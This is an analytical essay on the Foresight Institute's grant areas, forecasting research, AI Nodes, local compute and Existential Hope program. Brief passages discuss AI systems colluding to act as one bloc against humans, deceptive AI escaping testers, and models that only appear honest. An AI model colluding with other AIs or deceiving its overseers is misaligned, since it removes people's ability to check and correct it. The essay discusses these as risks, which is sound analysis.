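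Concentrated power has other dangers. A single project could lock in its own values permanently, attract ruthless people to its leadership, and miss a deceptive AI that more independent testers would have caught. These are good reasons to fear a single controller, but the book goes further and calls a takeover by one power something to prevent "at all costs". *Cooperation with and between AGIs* objects that this can't be literally right, since life under an AI dictator with Vladimir Putin's goals would still be much better than extinction. That seems correct, so a small increase in the chance of extinction could outweigh a large reduction in the chance of tyranny.

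Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, doubts that many AIs would stay separate in any useful sense. He expects them to strike bargains with each other and then act as one, leaving people out. The AIs would still check and balance each other, but to outsiders they would look like a single government. The 2022 reply to the book calls this plausible but predicts that it will take a while, because early AIs may not understand each other very well. It also describes a more hopeful case, in which many AIs each have roughly human values with some random errors. If the errors were independent, a compromise among 100 AIs would have about a tenth of the error of one. But developers train their models on similar data with similar methods, so the AIs will share many mistakes that a compromise doesn't remove.

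The objection Foresight has answered least well is that people could lose their influence without any attack or conspiracy. *Liberty by Design* asks how people will influence companies and governments that no longer run on human work. A company could replace its staff because AI is cheaper, and a government could replace its clerks and later its soldiers. Each step would be voluntary and might look sensible. Eventually, people could no longer exert influence by striking or refusing orders, because neither companies nor governments would need their work.

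The book's answer is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The principle is sound, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a living. If an AI that costs $1 an hour to run writes ten reports in that time, a person who writes one report an hour can't earn more than ten cents an hour. Instead of wages, people could live on property, such as the rights to resources in space that Miller, Peterson and Duettmann proposed in 2017. But property is worth something only as long as the powerful respect it. The Amish, a religious community that avoids much modern technology, do well in North America partly because their neighbours leave them alone. According to the 2022 reply, they couldn't keep their culture going in Europe.

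The human empowerment research in Foresight's 2026 call comes closest to this problem, but it may not go far enough. As AI improves, human control will lead to better results in fewer cases, so the argument for keeping it will rest increasingly on self-government and on decisions that people can't reverse. Both are harder to measure than results, and Foresight plans to give smaller grants for human empowerment than for decentralized alignment.

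## Why does it also fund automated research, nanotechnology and longevity?

Foresight funds automated research because it expects AI to do more and more of science, and it wants safety research to speed up along with other fields. Nanotechnology and longevity are older interests that the institute has gradually moved into the same program. By most definitions, neither is AI safety, and Foresight largely accepted this in the first half of 2026.

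In November 2024, the Foresight Institute added automated research and forecasting as its fourth funding area, alongside security, neurotechnology and multipolar AI. Two months later, it launched separate "fast grants" of about $10,000 each for longevity and molecular nanotechnology, which it announced in *New Bio & Nano Grants, Vision Weekend & Feynman Prizes Winners* (2025). According to its *Longevity Biotechnology Grant*, staff aimed to decide within two weeks of each deadline, much faster than for the AI safety grants. By 2026, Foresight had merged all these grants into one program.

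At first the merged program still separated AI safety from longevity and nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute told applicants that its AI safety criteria "do not apply" to those two areas, and it gave them smaller grants. The autumn 2026 call has no such exemption. Foresight now plans its smaller grants for two other areas, human empowerment and AI insurance and open governance. Both are much closer to AI safety than nanotechnology is.

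The seven areas in the autumn call include neither forecasting nor automated research, but Foresight now looks for automation in every proposal.

### What counts as AI-first

AI has to do the main work in an AI-first project. The Foresight Institute asks for projects that would have been too expensive, slow or complex without AI, or that do more than add AI to an existing research program. It also wants applicants to pick a narrow bottleneck and propose something they can build, test or measure.

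Two chemists might each ask for $60,000 to make a molecular hinge that opens and closes on command. The first plans to have AI design and simulate 50,000 candidates, pay a laboratory to make the best 30, and use the results to improve the next round. This project would qualify because nobody could design 50,000 hinges by hand. The second plans to pay a researcher for a year to make 30 variants of a known hinge, using a chatbot only to summarize the literature. This project probably wouldn't qualify, even if its chemistry were better.

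The rule suits Foresight's budget, since $60,000 buys little staff time but quite a lot of computing. Its drawback is that some important problems are held back by slow physical work. Foresight seems to know this, because it gives cheaper brain preservation as an example of a project it would like to fund, and most of that work is done in a laboratory.

### The forecasting grants

Foresight's case for automated forecasting is that people don't have time to keep forecasts up to date for every important technology, let alone for how they affect each other. AI systems could do this continuously and might warn of a danger early enough for somebody to act.

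In March 2025 the Foresight Institute announced a grant to Benjamin Wilson of Metaculus, a forecasting website, for an open-source forecasting bot and research tools. The product appears to be *forecasting-tools*, a free package that matches the description. Its bot searches for news about a question, makes several independent predictions and combines them. In the package's example, the bot researches each question three times and makes five predictions from each round, for a total of 15. A simpler test run cost less than two cents a question. Some of the other tools are less polished. The developers write that the tool that works out how often something has happened in the past gives decent results about half the time.

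Paul Schneider's grant is easier to assess, because he published the results and named Foresight as the funder. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) tested whether AI models forecast better after reading each other's reasoning, as human experts often do. They took 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament and gave each one to a group of three models. Each model made a forecast alone, then saw the whole group's forecasts and arguments and forecast again. The group's answer was the median forecast.

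They scored the answers by log loss, which is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the group gave to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better. When the group contained three different models with the same information, discussion cut the average from 0.501 to 0.481, or about 4%. This means the typical probability given to the actual outcome rose from roughly 61% to 62%. Three copies of the same model did slightly worse after discussion, though that could be chance. It makes sense that discussion didn't help them, since copies tend to make the same mistakes and give each other little new information.

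Even the small gain is uncertain. A result that strong would appear by chance about 1.7% of the time, but Schneider and Schramm made four such comparisons, and the usual correction for that lowers the threshold to 1.25%. They also wanted to test whether models gain by pooling different facts, but couldn't because the extra facts they supplied didn't improve the forecasts.

In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), a system called InfoDelphi gave its agents different evidence and let them discuss 375 questions based on prediction markets. Its Brier score, a measure of squared error, was 12–18% better than the best alternatives' scores. Most of the benefit of discussion disappeared when all the agents had the same evidence.

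Another grant went to Adam Binksmith of AI Digest for the AI Village. In this project, AI agents with their own virtual computers pursue loosely defined goals for long periods while the public watches and chats with them. The Foresight Institute hoped it would make AI's abilities and limits obvious to the public, and perhaps reproduce behaviour such as deception in public view. The project is more public education than automated research. AI Digest also raised $97,000 from four grant-makers on Manifund.

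### How good are AI forecasts now?

The best AI systems are now about as good as the best human forecasters, at least on questions that somebody can settle within a few months. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus compared a team of ten top bots with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. For a yes-or-no question, the score was

100 × ln(bots' probability for the true outcome ÷ professionals' probability)

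The bots averaged −1.25, too close to zero to show that the professionals were really better. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had averaged −20.03. If the professionals gave the true outcome a 70% chance, a score of −20 means the bots gave it 57%, and a score of −1.25 means they gave it 69%. Nine of the ten professionals still individually outscored every bot.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, is a little more favourable to AI. Several systems were statistically level with superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records), and the leading system ranked above them on questions from prediction markets. But the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the institute had to estimate how the same people would have done on newer questions.

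Foresight can claim little credit for this. Open Philanthropy gave $532,400 for Metaculus's tournaments, and much of the progress came from better models that AI companies would have built anyway. Among the bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey, the ten best all used GPT-5.2 or a later version. But good tools seem to matter more than they used to. Metaculus also enters simple bots that give a model some news and one standard prompt, and it reports that the best of them placed second in the second quarter of 2025 but only 18th in spring 2026. Hobbyists built seven of the ten best bots, so a small grant could plausibly pay for a good one, although these hobbyists evidently didn't need grants.

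The most useful forecasts for AI safety are about events years away, and a tournament can't test those quickly. Foresight has therefore asked for "past-casting", in which researchers train a model only on data up to a past date and test it on what came next. For example, a model trained only on text written up to 2010 could forecast events in 2020.

### Does automated research help safety more than it helps capabilities?

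In its call for the fourth area, the Foresight Institute asked for open-source "AI scientists" that read papers, propose hypotheses, run experiments and evaluate the results. The worry is that AI developers can use the same software to build more powerful models sooner.

Suppose a tool makes safety research *a* times as fast and AI development *b* times as fast. AGI then arrives in 1/*b* of the time, so the amount of safety research that people finish before AGI changes by a factor of

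*a*/*b*

If AGI is five years away and safety researchers finish ten projects a year, they will finish 50 before it arrives. A tool that doubles the speed of both safety research and AGI development gives them 20 projects a year for two and a half years, which is still 50, and governments lose half the time they had to prepare. A tool that doubles the speed of safety research but speeds up development by only 10% gives them about 91 projects.

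For a general research assistant, *a* may well be smaller than *b*. A developer can quickly see whether a change made a model score higher or cost less to train, so an automated system can try thousands of changes and keep the good ones. A safety researcher often can't tell whether a model has become honest or has only learned to look honest, so someone has to spend time checking the automated work. Developers also have far more computing power for experiments.

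Differential technology development responds by favoring tools for which *a* is clearly larger. Foresight has thought along these lines for years. *Accelerating Toward Futures of Existential Hope* described the institute's technical workshops as a way of "selectively advancing beneficial technologies". In its call for automated research, Foresight gave preference to tools for testing models, aligning them and understanding their inner workings, and asked applicants to plan against misuse.

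Some of these tools are more selective than others in helping safety work. A forecast of when AI will be able to design a dangerous virus could help a government a great deal but is of little use for training a model. Benchmarks such as Dawn Song's help both safety work and model training. Software that can plan and run any experiment isn't selective at all, and Foresight's open-source rule means that anyone can have it.

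A better defence is that the grants are too small to do much harm. AI companies already build their own research tools with far larger budgets than Foresight's, so a $100,000 grant leaves *b* very close to 1. Safety researchers outside those companies have less money, so the same grant could make a real difference to them. But a general AI scientist funded by Foresight probably won't help safety researchers much either, since they can use better-funded ones. For example, the British research agency ARIA is spending £6 million over nine months on systems that plan and run physical experiments, according to its *AI Scientist*.

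That leaves tools that only safety researchers want, and computing power for people who can't afford it. A grant to Lovkush Agarwal is a good example. It bought more computing power for a team at AI Safety Camp, which brings people together to work on safety projects. The team planned to automate jobs such as improving research ideas and writing code, and to study how safety researchers already use AI. That study could have produced a rough estimate of *a*. Foresight lists the project among its past grants but gives no results, and it offers no estimate of *a* or *b* for any other tool. On this evidence, the narrow grants are a reasonable bet, but the broader idea that automating research favours safety has little support.

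### Nanotechnology

*AI-first science*, the science part of the Foresight Institute's autumn 2026 call, argues that AI has become the designer Drexler expected in 1986, but that the machines to build its designs are late. Researchers can move single atoms with the tip of a microscope, design new proteins and fold DNA into chosen shapes, but nobody has combined these methods to build molecular machines that do useful work. Foresight thinks the field spans too many disciplines for universities and is too far from a product for investors.

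The Foresight Institute wants AI tools that design and simulate realistic nanomachines, laboratory systems that learn from each attempt to make one, and demonstrations of single assembly steps. It hopes this work will lead to cheap, clean manufacturing of almost anything. It has also mentioned healing the biosphere and affordable space travel.

Foresight's view of AI weakens the case for funding nanotechnology now. If AGI arrives soon and goes well, it should be able to do in weeks the work that a $50,000 grant funds for a year. If it goes badly, better nanotechnology won't help and might give a hostile AI or government another weapon. This argument doesn't apply to work on defences, which Foresight also invites. Differential technology development implies that defences should come before the nanotechnology itself, but they are only one of the three kinds of project that Foresight gives as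 examples.

### Longevity and biostasis

Foresight gives a humane reason for the longevity grants. If AI goes well, it expects ageing to become a much easier problem, and it wants to help "people alive today make it to that future". The aim is "longevity escape velocity", the point at which life expectancy grows faster than people age. Suppose someone has *R* years left and medicine adds *g* years for each year that passes. That person then lives about

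*R*/(1 − *g*)

more years. With 15 years left and a gain of six months a year, the total is 30. As *g* approaches 1, it grows without limit.

In 2026 Foresight emphasized two approaches to longevity. Replacement means exchanging old tissue for young, from cells to whole organs and even parts of the brain, so that doctors don't have to understand everything that goes wrong with age. Biostasis means reversibly halting the body's processes so that a dying patient can wait for a cure. Preserving a whole person this way is a distant goal, but storing organs would be useful much sooner, because surgeons usually have to transplant a donated heart within hours.

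The reasoning is strongest if good AI medicine is a few decades away, since many people alive now would otherwise miss it. If it is only three years away, a grant that produces a promising result in mice in 2028 will save almost nobody. Yet Foresight's criteria assume that AGI is near. Biostasis avoids this problem in principle, because a preserved patient can wait as long as necessary, but only if the preservation works. All these benefits also depend on AI going well, so anyone who wants people to reach that future has a strong reason to fund safety first.

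Two of the seven areas in the 2026 call, longevity and nanotechnology, have little to do with AI safety, and Foresight doesn't say how it will divide the money among the seven. Research in both can still be worth funding for its own sake, but donors who want to pay only for safety can tell Foresight, which invites them to state their preferences.

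## What do the AI Nodes and workshops do?

In 2026 Foresight began tying its grants to two offices, called AI Nodes, in San Francisco and Berlin. Grantees and other researchers can work there and use computers that Foresight controls. Foresight runs the Nodes year-round for roughly the same purpose as its one- to three-day workshops, which is to bring together people from different fields and fund some of the ideas they come up with.

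### The hubs

Foresight announced the Nodes in November 2025 and opened both on April 1, 2026, according to Bradley Royes, who manages the Berlin Node and keeps a public diary about it. A project can apply for a grant, a desk, computing power or any mix of these. Foresight wrote in its launch post on LessWrong that people without a grant can get a desk or computing power for free.

The Berlin Node is in CIC Berlin, a shared office building, next door to a hub for AI start-ups. By June its residents had a weekly day together with a shared lunch, and the local group AI Safety Berlin was about to get nine desks next door. One grantee, Aurélien Nicolas, works on cryptographic identities for AI agents, so that people can hold an agent accountable as it exchanges data with others. Royes also describes a lunch at which two visiting researchers ended up discussing whether to bring a brain-scanning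 rig to the July workshop. Sharing a room leads to unplanned conversations like this one, but it's hard to judge their value after two months.

The San Francisco Node is in the Mission District, and 267 people came to its launch party, according to Foresight's event page (*Foresight's San Francisco AI Node*). Foresight's announcements don't give the number of people who work at either Node. Foresight's list of current grantees is incomplete, since its six names don't include Nicolas.

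The announcements also don't describe the hardware or give the amount Foresight has raised for the Nodes. In March Foresight described the Berlin computers as "coming online soon", and by the autumn it was offering access to "private compute clusters". These are probably small. Foresight Institute's *Systems Administrator & Compute Support*, a job advertisement for San Francisco, is for a contractor to look after shared Nvidia servers for 2 to 10 hours a week. Foresight advertised a similar job in Berlin.

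The Nodes have changed who is likely to get a grant. In its November newsletter, the Foresight Institute said it would accept projects that wanted only money "in exceptional cases", and it still had this rule in mid-2026. The autumn call softened the rule to a strong preference for people who work at a Node regularly or come for a sprint, a short period of intensive work. This still favors people who can move and can work on a laptop, so it suits software research much better than research on brain tissue. Ed Boyden works at MIT, Florian Tramèr in Zurich and Gernot Heiser in Sydney, and a professor with a laboratory full of students can't easily move to Berlin.

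Foresight's first affiliated hub, which it calls an xNode, is in Cape Town. Its partner there, the Cape Institute for Safe AI, trains people in southern Africa to work on risks from AI. The institute appears to be the new name of AI Safety South Africa, which raised money on Manifund for a research fellowship on cooperative AI. The fellowship's closing event in Cape Town drew more than 80 guests, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. So Foresight has partnered with a group that was already active, which is cheaper and less risky than starting a new hub.

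The Foresight Institute also invites other groups to start Nodes. It offers suitable teams advice on computers, a little seed money and a place in its network, and the teams keep their own governance. The institute doesn't say how much money or hardware Cape Town received.

### Why own the computers?

Part of the autumn 2026 call covers "local compute", meaning AI computers that individuals or communities own and keep on site. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* argues that open models, which anyone can download, are now good enough for serious research, but that most researchers still rent the computers to run them on. Renters may face steep price rises, have their data exposed, or lose access if the owner or a government decides that the chips are more useful elsewhere. Foresight also applies the argument beyond researchers. It argues that if people come to need AI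 to work and think, they will need access to computing to have a say in the future, and that owning the computers is the surest way to have that access.

It therefore wants to fund a cluster that an average person can set up at home, software that runs it without an expert, and a business plan for selling such clusters widely.

The call supports this with the claim that five companies hold 71% of the world's AI compute. This matches Epoch AI's estimate that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the computing power in its data at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The data don't cover every chip in the world, and they record who owns the chips, not who uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading AI developers don't own the chips they train on. So OpenAI also rents computing power, although much more of it than any university. The 71% figure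 is good evidence that a few companies could cut off other people's access, but weaker evidence that they will, because companies that compete for customers have a reason to keep them.

Whether owning is cheaper depends mostly on how busy the machine is. The largest known AI data center cost $35 billion and has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, according to Epoch AI. That makes $50,000 per H100, including the building and the power supply. A small buyer doesn't need a new building but gets no bulk discount, so the figure is only a rough guide. If a chip lasts four years, or 35,040 hours, and works a fraction *u* of that time, an hour of work costs

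$50,000 ÷ (35,040 × *u*) + electricity

The data center has about 1.6 kilowatts of power capacity per H100. Drawing that much power would cost 47 cents an hour at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. An hour of work then costs $1.90 if the chip is always in use and $7.60 if it is in use a fifth of the time, excluding the administrator's pay.

If a cloud company charges $3 an hour, owning a chip is cheaper only if it is busy more than about 56% of the time. A shared Node might be that busy, but a home cluster probably won't be, since it sits idle while its owner is asleep or at work. Foresight suggests that owners sell their idle time through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. This would help with the cost, but the owner would then be running strangers' requests on the machine meant to keep private data safe.

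The calculation changes if prices rise. Jack Clark discussed Dwarkesh Patel's argument that computing may become more than ten times as expensive in the coming years because AI systems will find such valuable uses for it. At $30 an hour, a chip bought at today's price would pay for itself if it were used just 5% of the time. Patel expects the high prices to be temporary, but they could easily last as long as the chip. But Epoch AI finds that the cost of getting a given level of performance from a language model has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task. So even if chip time becomes more expensive, answers of the same quality could become cheaper, and a researcher with modest needs may never notice the shortage. Buying chips now is a reasonable bet on rising prices, and Foresight should describe it that way.

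The argument about data leaks is only partly convincing. A researcher who owns the server doesn't have to trust a cloud company with patients' records or an unpublished security flaw, but somebody still has to protect the server, and cloud companies employ large security teams. In its advertisements for administrators, Foresight lists "basic security hardening knowledge" under "nice to have" and expects a reply within about 16 hours. A competent hacker might find a server like that easier to break into than a cloud account.

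The risk of losing access is the best of the three reasons to own the chips, because no contract fully protects a small customer in a shortage or an emergency. But the open models provide most of what Foresight wants for open science, whether or not it owns the chips. A researcher who downloads a model can look inside it, retrain it and repeat an experiment next year on any computer, including a rented one.

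### What small clusters can't do

A Node can't train anything close to a leading model. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Eight H100s, each doing 400 trillion useful operations per second, would need about 5,000 years to do that many. Even a hundred Nodes with a hundred H100s each would have only about 0.6% of the computing power of OpenAI, which has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. Foresight's hope that its network will become "a meaningful alternative to centralized AI development" is therefore out of reach for training large models, but small clusters are enough to test an open model's safeguards or run an assistant on private files.

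In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski (2026), a co-founder of the software company Databricks, makes a broader case for open research. He argues that if AI could endanger the whole species, more of the best researchers should be studying it, without needing permission from a few secretive laboratories. This is a good argument, but owning a server doesn't remove the need for permission, because the most capable models are closed and their owners decide who may examine them.

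Tangermann (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Absolutely Hates the Idea of People Running Their Own AI* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks it makes no sense for people to run their own models at home. Altman has an obvious interest in the question because OpenAI sells access to models. But the hours a home machine sits idle do support his view on cost grounds, at least at current prices.

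Misuse is a more serious objection. A cloud company can cut off a customer it catches planning a cyber attack, but nobody can cut off the owner of a private cluster, which is the reason for having one. The blogger pgasawa adds in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* that nobody can yet enforce safeguards on an open model after its release. Pgasawa writes that weaker open models would avoid the danger but leave power as concentrated as before. This is awkward for Foresight, because home clusters that do more to spread power can also cause more harm when misused.

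Foresight concedes in its call that open compute "can be dangerous in some ways" and rightly replies that centralization has risks too, but none of the call's example projects is about preventing misuse. The Nodes pose little risk because Foresight's staff choose who gets in. A business that sells clusters to anybody has no such check, and Foresight has defended that part of its plan least.

Other projects also help researchers who can't afford computing. Ai2, a nonprofit AI laboratory, has opened a large shared cluster for open research with backing from the US National Science Foundation. The cluster can support much bigger experiments than a Node can, but it has a single operator. A group that spoke at the University of Cambridge built its own server, shared it with other academics, and reported "significant engineering friction". Foresight's Nodes are closer to that group's server, and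 they will need more than a few hours of an administrator's time if many projects come to rely on them.

### Workshops as a method

Foresight's technical workshops follow much the same plan. It invites about 50 to 60 researchers, engineers and funders, most of whom pay to attend. After short talks, the participants choose their own topics and split into working groups. At the end, the groups usually pitch projects for a possible prize, and they can apply for Foresight's grants. Foresight budgets $10,000 for each prize as seed money, enough to pay one engineer for about a month, and hopes to award five a year across its events.

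Most discussions are held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The rule helps people speak more freely, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to trace an idea back to the meeting where it began.

Foresight ran three AI workshops around San Francisco in 2024, including a hackathon on designing institutions. Foresight Institute's *2024 AGI:Cryptography, Security, and Multipolar Scenarios Workshop* (2024) describes the one held on May 14 and 15 at the top of the Salesforce Tower. It was meant to bring together AI researchers and cryptographers, who Foresight thought had only begun to work with each other. One talk proposed SecureDNA, a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA, as a model for testing AI's dangerous abilities safely. Others covered model weight theft and wargames about advanced AI. Rao's *Foresight Neurotech,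 BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) describes the neurotechnology meeting held in Berkeley a week later. Foresight later funded Lisa Thiergart's work on protecting weights, but there is no evidence that this project came out of the May workshop.

The clearest results of the workshops are Foresight's own programs. The AI safety grants followed from the 2023 meeting. At the 2022 meeting, participants presented projects that included the Norm Hardy Prize for usable security and the Windfall Trust (Foresight Institute, 2022). Anna Yelizarova also gave a talk on the Windfall Trust there, so she probably arrived with the idea.

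Foresight and the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AIs and people, held Supercooperation in Seoul on July 5, 2026, to coincide with a big machine learning conference. The program in Foresight Institute's *Supercooperation* includes an hour and a half of working groups and no project prize. The event was valuable because it brought AI researchers together with people who had tried their tools on real voters.

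The best example came from Japan, where a party called Team Mirai lets citizens describe a problem to a chatbot. The chatbot asks follow-up questions and drafts a proposal for the citizen to confirm. If enough people support the proposal, the party's legislators may take it up. The party won eleven seats in the lower house in February 2026. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *'Supercooperation: The Future of AI for Democracy' Workshop Takeaways*, many of its bills are small and uncontroversial, and it takes no position of its own on divisive questions. Another team, from Singapore, built an AI agent that learns a user's views and argues for them in online debates. The user can read what the agent said and correct it. The team had built the system before it came to Seoul, and the petition website Change.org has since hired the team.

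At the end, 57 participants voted on 33 statements. The statement with the widest agreement was that most current AI tools for cooperation will fail under real political incentives. The organizers deserve credit for publishing this, since many participants build such tools and Foresight was about to ask for more of them in its autumn call. A funder that took the vote seriously would prefer projects that a party, city or company is ready to use, but Foresight doesn't ask for that in the call.

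The workshop most closely tied to a Node was AI for Frontier and Meta Science, in San Francisco from September 28 to 30, 2026. About 60 people worked on neurotechnology, longevity and nanotechnology, and better tools for science. Foresight Institute's *AI for Frontier & Meta Science* invited them to stay for a few weeks afterwards and keep building at the Node. This is a sensible improvement, because projects that begin at a workshop often end when the participants go home. The next grant deadline came a month later, so any grants to projects from the workshop will probably come in early 2027.

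Several participants came from well-funded companies, such as Google DeepMind and the brain-implant firm Synchron, and don't need a $50,000 grant. They may still be useful to the others as advisers, employers or investors.

Judging the method properly requires knowing what became of the winning projects, which Foresight's donation page doesn't report. The page's list of workshops still contains an editor's question, "Anything from 2025?" Foresight Institute's *Workshops* lists one from that year, a neurotechnology meeting in San Francisco in October. A list of every winner and what each had done a year later would cost almost nothing and would be much better evidence than the names of famous guests. Donors have good reason to ask for such a list, because Foresight's events cost more than a third as much as its grants in 2024.

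### Vision Weekends and the fellowship

Vision Weekends are larger conferences that include laboratory tours and costume parties. For its fortieth anniversary, Foresight planned three in 2026, in Puerto Rico, London and the San Francisco area. The conferences cover all of Foresight's fields, and Foresight says founders have met their first investors there.

The Foresight Fellowship lasts a year and has supported 272 people since 2017. Fellows get introductions to mentors and funders, career advice, paid travel to conferences and sometimes help with a US visa. They don't get a stipend, although many say early funding for projects is their biggest problem. Foresight is trying to raise an endowment to pay for stipends.

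Former fellows include Ben Garfinkel, who directs the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Jeff Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, a group that studies AI's hacking abilities. Another, Lewis Hammond, co-directs the Cooperative AI Foundation and helped close the Seoul workshop, so the network does bring people back to Foresight. It is hard to say how much the fellowship helped their careers, because Foresight accepts only 6% of applicants, and people that promising would often have done well without it. The benefit of visa help is clearer, since people can't take a job in a country they aren't allowed to enter.

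## What is existential hope, and what has the program done with it?

Foresight's workshops and fellowship mostly help people who already have a project in mind. Its Existential Hope program, which Beatrice Erkers runs, describes good futures so that more people will want to work toward them. The program's name comes from a short paper about probability and value.

### The original idea

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), Cotton-Barratt and Ord wanted a better definition of an existential catastrophe. Extinction alone seemed too narrow to them. If an inescapable totalitarian regime took over the world and a supervolcano killed everyone thousands of years later, the eruption would be bad, but most of the damage would have come with the regime. Nick Bostrom's definition covers this case because it includes the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. It works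 less well if there is a slight chance of escape, because then nobody can tell whether the loss is permanent.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Expected value is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by how likely each one is. If the future was worth 100 points and the regime leaves a 2% chance of getting it back, the expected value falls to 2. If that chance later disappears, it falls to 0. They count both drops as catastrophes, because the second, though a loss of only two points, removes all the expected value that was left.

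If people escape instead, expected value rises from 2 back to 100. This is an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly increases expected value. J. R. R. Tolkien invented the word "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. Existential hope is the chance of such an event. According to the paper, the origin of life was probably one, and the rise of intelligence may have been another.

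The word "causes" excludes events that are only evidence of a good future. Suppose a society builds giant telescopes only when it is already rich and peaceful. A new telescope is then a sign of a good future but not a cause of it. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves suggests handling such cases with "imaging", which roughly means asking what would happen if the event occurred and as little else as possible changed.

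Making the best outcomes more likely can matter as much as avoiding the worst. Suppose extinction is worth 0 points, a decent future 100 and a great future 1,000. The table compares halving the risk of extinction with doubling the chance of a great future. In both cases, the chance of a decent future changes so that the three probabilities still add up to 100%.

| | Value | Chance now | Half the extinction risk | Twice the chance of a great future |
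|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Decent future | 100 | 75% | 85% | 70% |
| Great future | 1,000 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Expected value | | 125 | 135 | 170 |

Halving the risk adds 10 points and removing it entirely adds 20, while doubling the chance of a great future adds 45. None of these changes is clearly a eucatastrophe, though the paper sets no threshold. An event that raised the chance of a great future to 50% would surely qualify, since it would bring the total to 530.

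The result depends heavily on valuing a great future at 1,000. If it is worth only 200, doubling its chance adds 5 points, while halving the risk of extinction still adds 10. The two gains are equal if it is worth 300. Nobody knows the right number, and someone who wants to settle other galaxies will pick a much larger one than someone who wants a quiet village. *Democratising Risk* objects that definitions based on expected value are very similar to Bostrom's, which it calls techno-utopian. The table also leaves out how hard each change would be to achieve.

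### From a chance to a picture

Foresight uses the term much more broadly. Existential Hope's *What if the future could actually be good?*, which introduces the program's newsletter, defines existential hope as the belief that people can build a future in which humanity flourishes. Under the 2015 definition, existential hope is a probability, so it could be high even if everybody was gloomy. A picture of a pleasant future can also fit the program without containing any event that greatly raises expected value. The Foresight Institute says it collects such pictures because "we cannot create what we cannot imagine."

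The program's early visions of the future were rough. *Existential Hope Day 2023* (Duettmann and Erkers, 2023) describes a one-day meeting in San Francisco that February, where Ord was one of the speakers and participants produced six scenarios. In one of them, "Good Singularity", technology advances at the best possible speed and always in line with human values. Everyone receives a basic income, and a "true truth system" makes society transparent and accountable. After ten years there are fewer wars and Congress has higher approval ratings, and after fifty years the world is peaceful and just.

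This is closer to a wish list than a scenario. It assumes that AI will have the right values, though ensuring that is the main problem in AI safety, and it doesn't explain how the truth system would determine what is true. The other five scenarios feature AI-assisted learning, homes in space, AI coaching, flying electric bicycles, and communities with an AI mediator. The writers had only part of a day, so it would be unfair to expect much more.

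The next year's event, on February 5 and 6, 2024, was more practical. Foresight and the Future of Life Institute brought 61 people to the Salesforce Tower to design institutions for "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. *Existential Hope Transformative AI Institution Design Hackathon* (Erkers, 2024) reports that when participants voted on the most pressing goals, global governance got 40 of the 142 votes and safe development got 31. Imagining futures and planning for them, the category closest to the program's own work, got 14 and tied for last place.

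The participants then built prototypes of nine institutions, and six judges scored them for impact, feasibility and quality. The Flourishing Foundation, which wanted to measure how AI products affect their users' well-being and certify the good ones, won $10,000. An app might then get credit for leaving people happier after a month, whereas companies now tend to count the hours people spend on it. Two runners-up won $5,000 each. The Global Deliberation Coordinator would bring together a representative sample of the world's people to discuss questions such as AI, and offer this as a service to governments and companies. The Scenario Planning Institution would study futures that large organizations overlook.

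Some proposals were more ambitious. One team planned an open-source operating system for brain-computer interfaces, and its goals included raising everyone's baseline happiness "by three orders of magnitude".

*Designing Governance for Transformative AI* (Duettmann and Erkers, May 2024) said that all three winners were on their way to becoming real institutions. It listed the scenario project as the Transformative Simulations Research Institute, which planned to use wargames and role-play. A prize of $5,000 or $10,000 pays for a few weeks of work at most, so the winners' survival depended on other funders.

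### Courses, contests and memes

In 2025 the program began to focus on beginners. Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning positive futures with technology* lists a Foresight course that teaches worldbuilding and backcasting. Worldbuilding means describing an imagined society in enough detail that its parts fit together, and backcasting means working backwards from it to the present. For example, if a student wants every village clinic to have a reliable AI doctor in 2035, regulators may have to approve one by 2033, which means starting trials by 2030 and collecting patient data now. Backcasting seems the most useful part of the method because it produces specific tasks with dates.

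Existential Hope's *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course* is free, takes an hour and a half, and requires no prior knowledge. Guest lecturers include Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, the economist Anton Korinek, and the historian and novelist Ada Palmer. The user elte, who posts for the program, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the course probably wouldn't offer new concepts to people who already worry about AI. It is meant to bring in newcomers, especially from outside technical fields.

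Anyone who finished the course could enter the program's $10,000 AI Futures Challenge, which closed on June 30, 2026. The best world would win $5,000, and there were five smaller prizes in categories such as best institution. The program looked for imagination, coherence, hopefulness, and a plausible path from today. The Future of Life Institute had already held its own contest for hopeful worlds with strong AI, with prizes of up to $100,000. Its *Worldbuilding competition* gives the same reason, that the media mostly portray the future as a dystopia.

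The meme prize asked for much shorter work. In *Launching the $10,000 Existential Hope Meme Prize*, elte (2025) argued that metaphors strongly affect how people think, and that the best-known ones about the future are dark, such as *1984*, *Black Mirror* and the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that turns the world into paperclips. According to the Foresight Institute, the prize drew nearly 400 entries. The judges included the psychologist Steven Pinker.

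The winning entry was a video called "Voices From 2099". Tabarrok (2025) recommended it to readers of the economics blog Marginal Revolution as a "great little video", so at least one entry reached people outside Foresight's circle.

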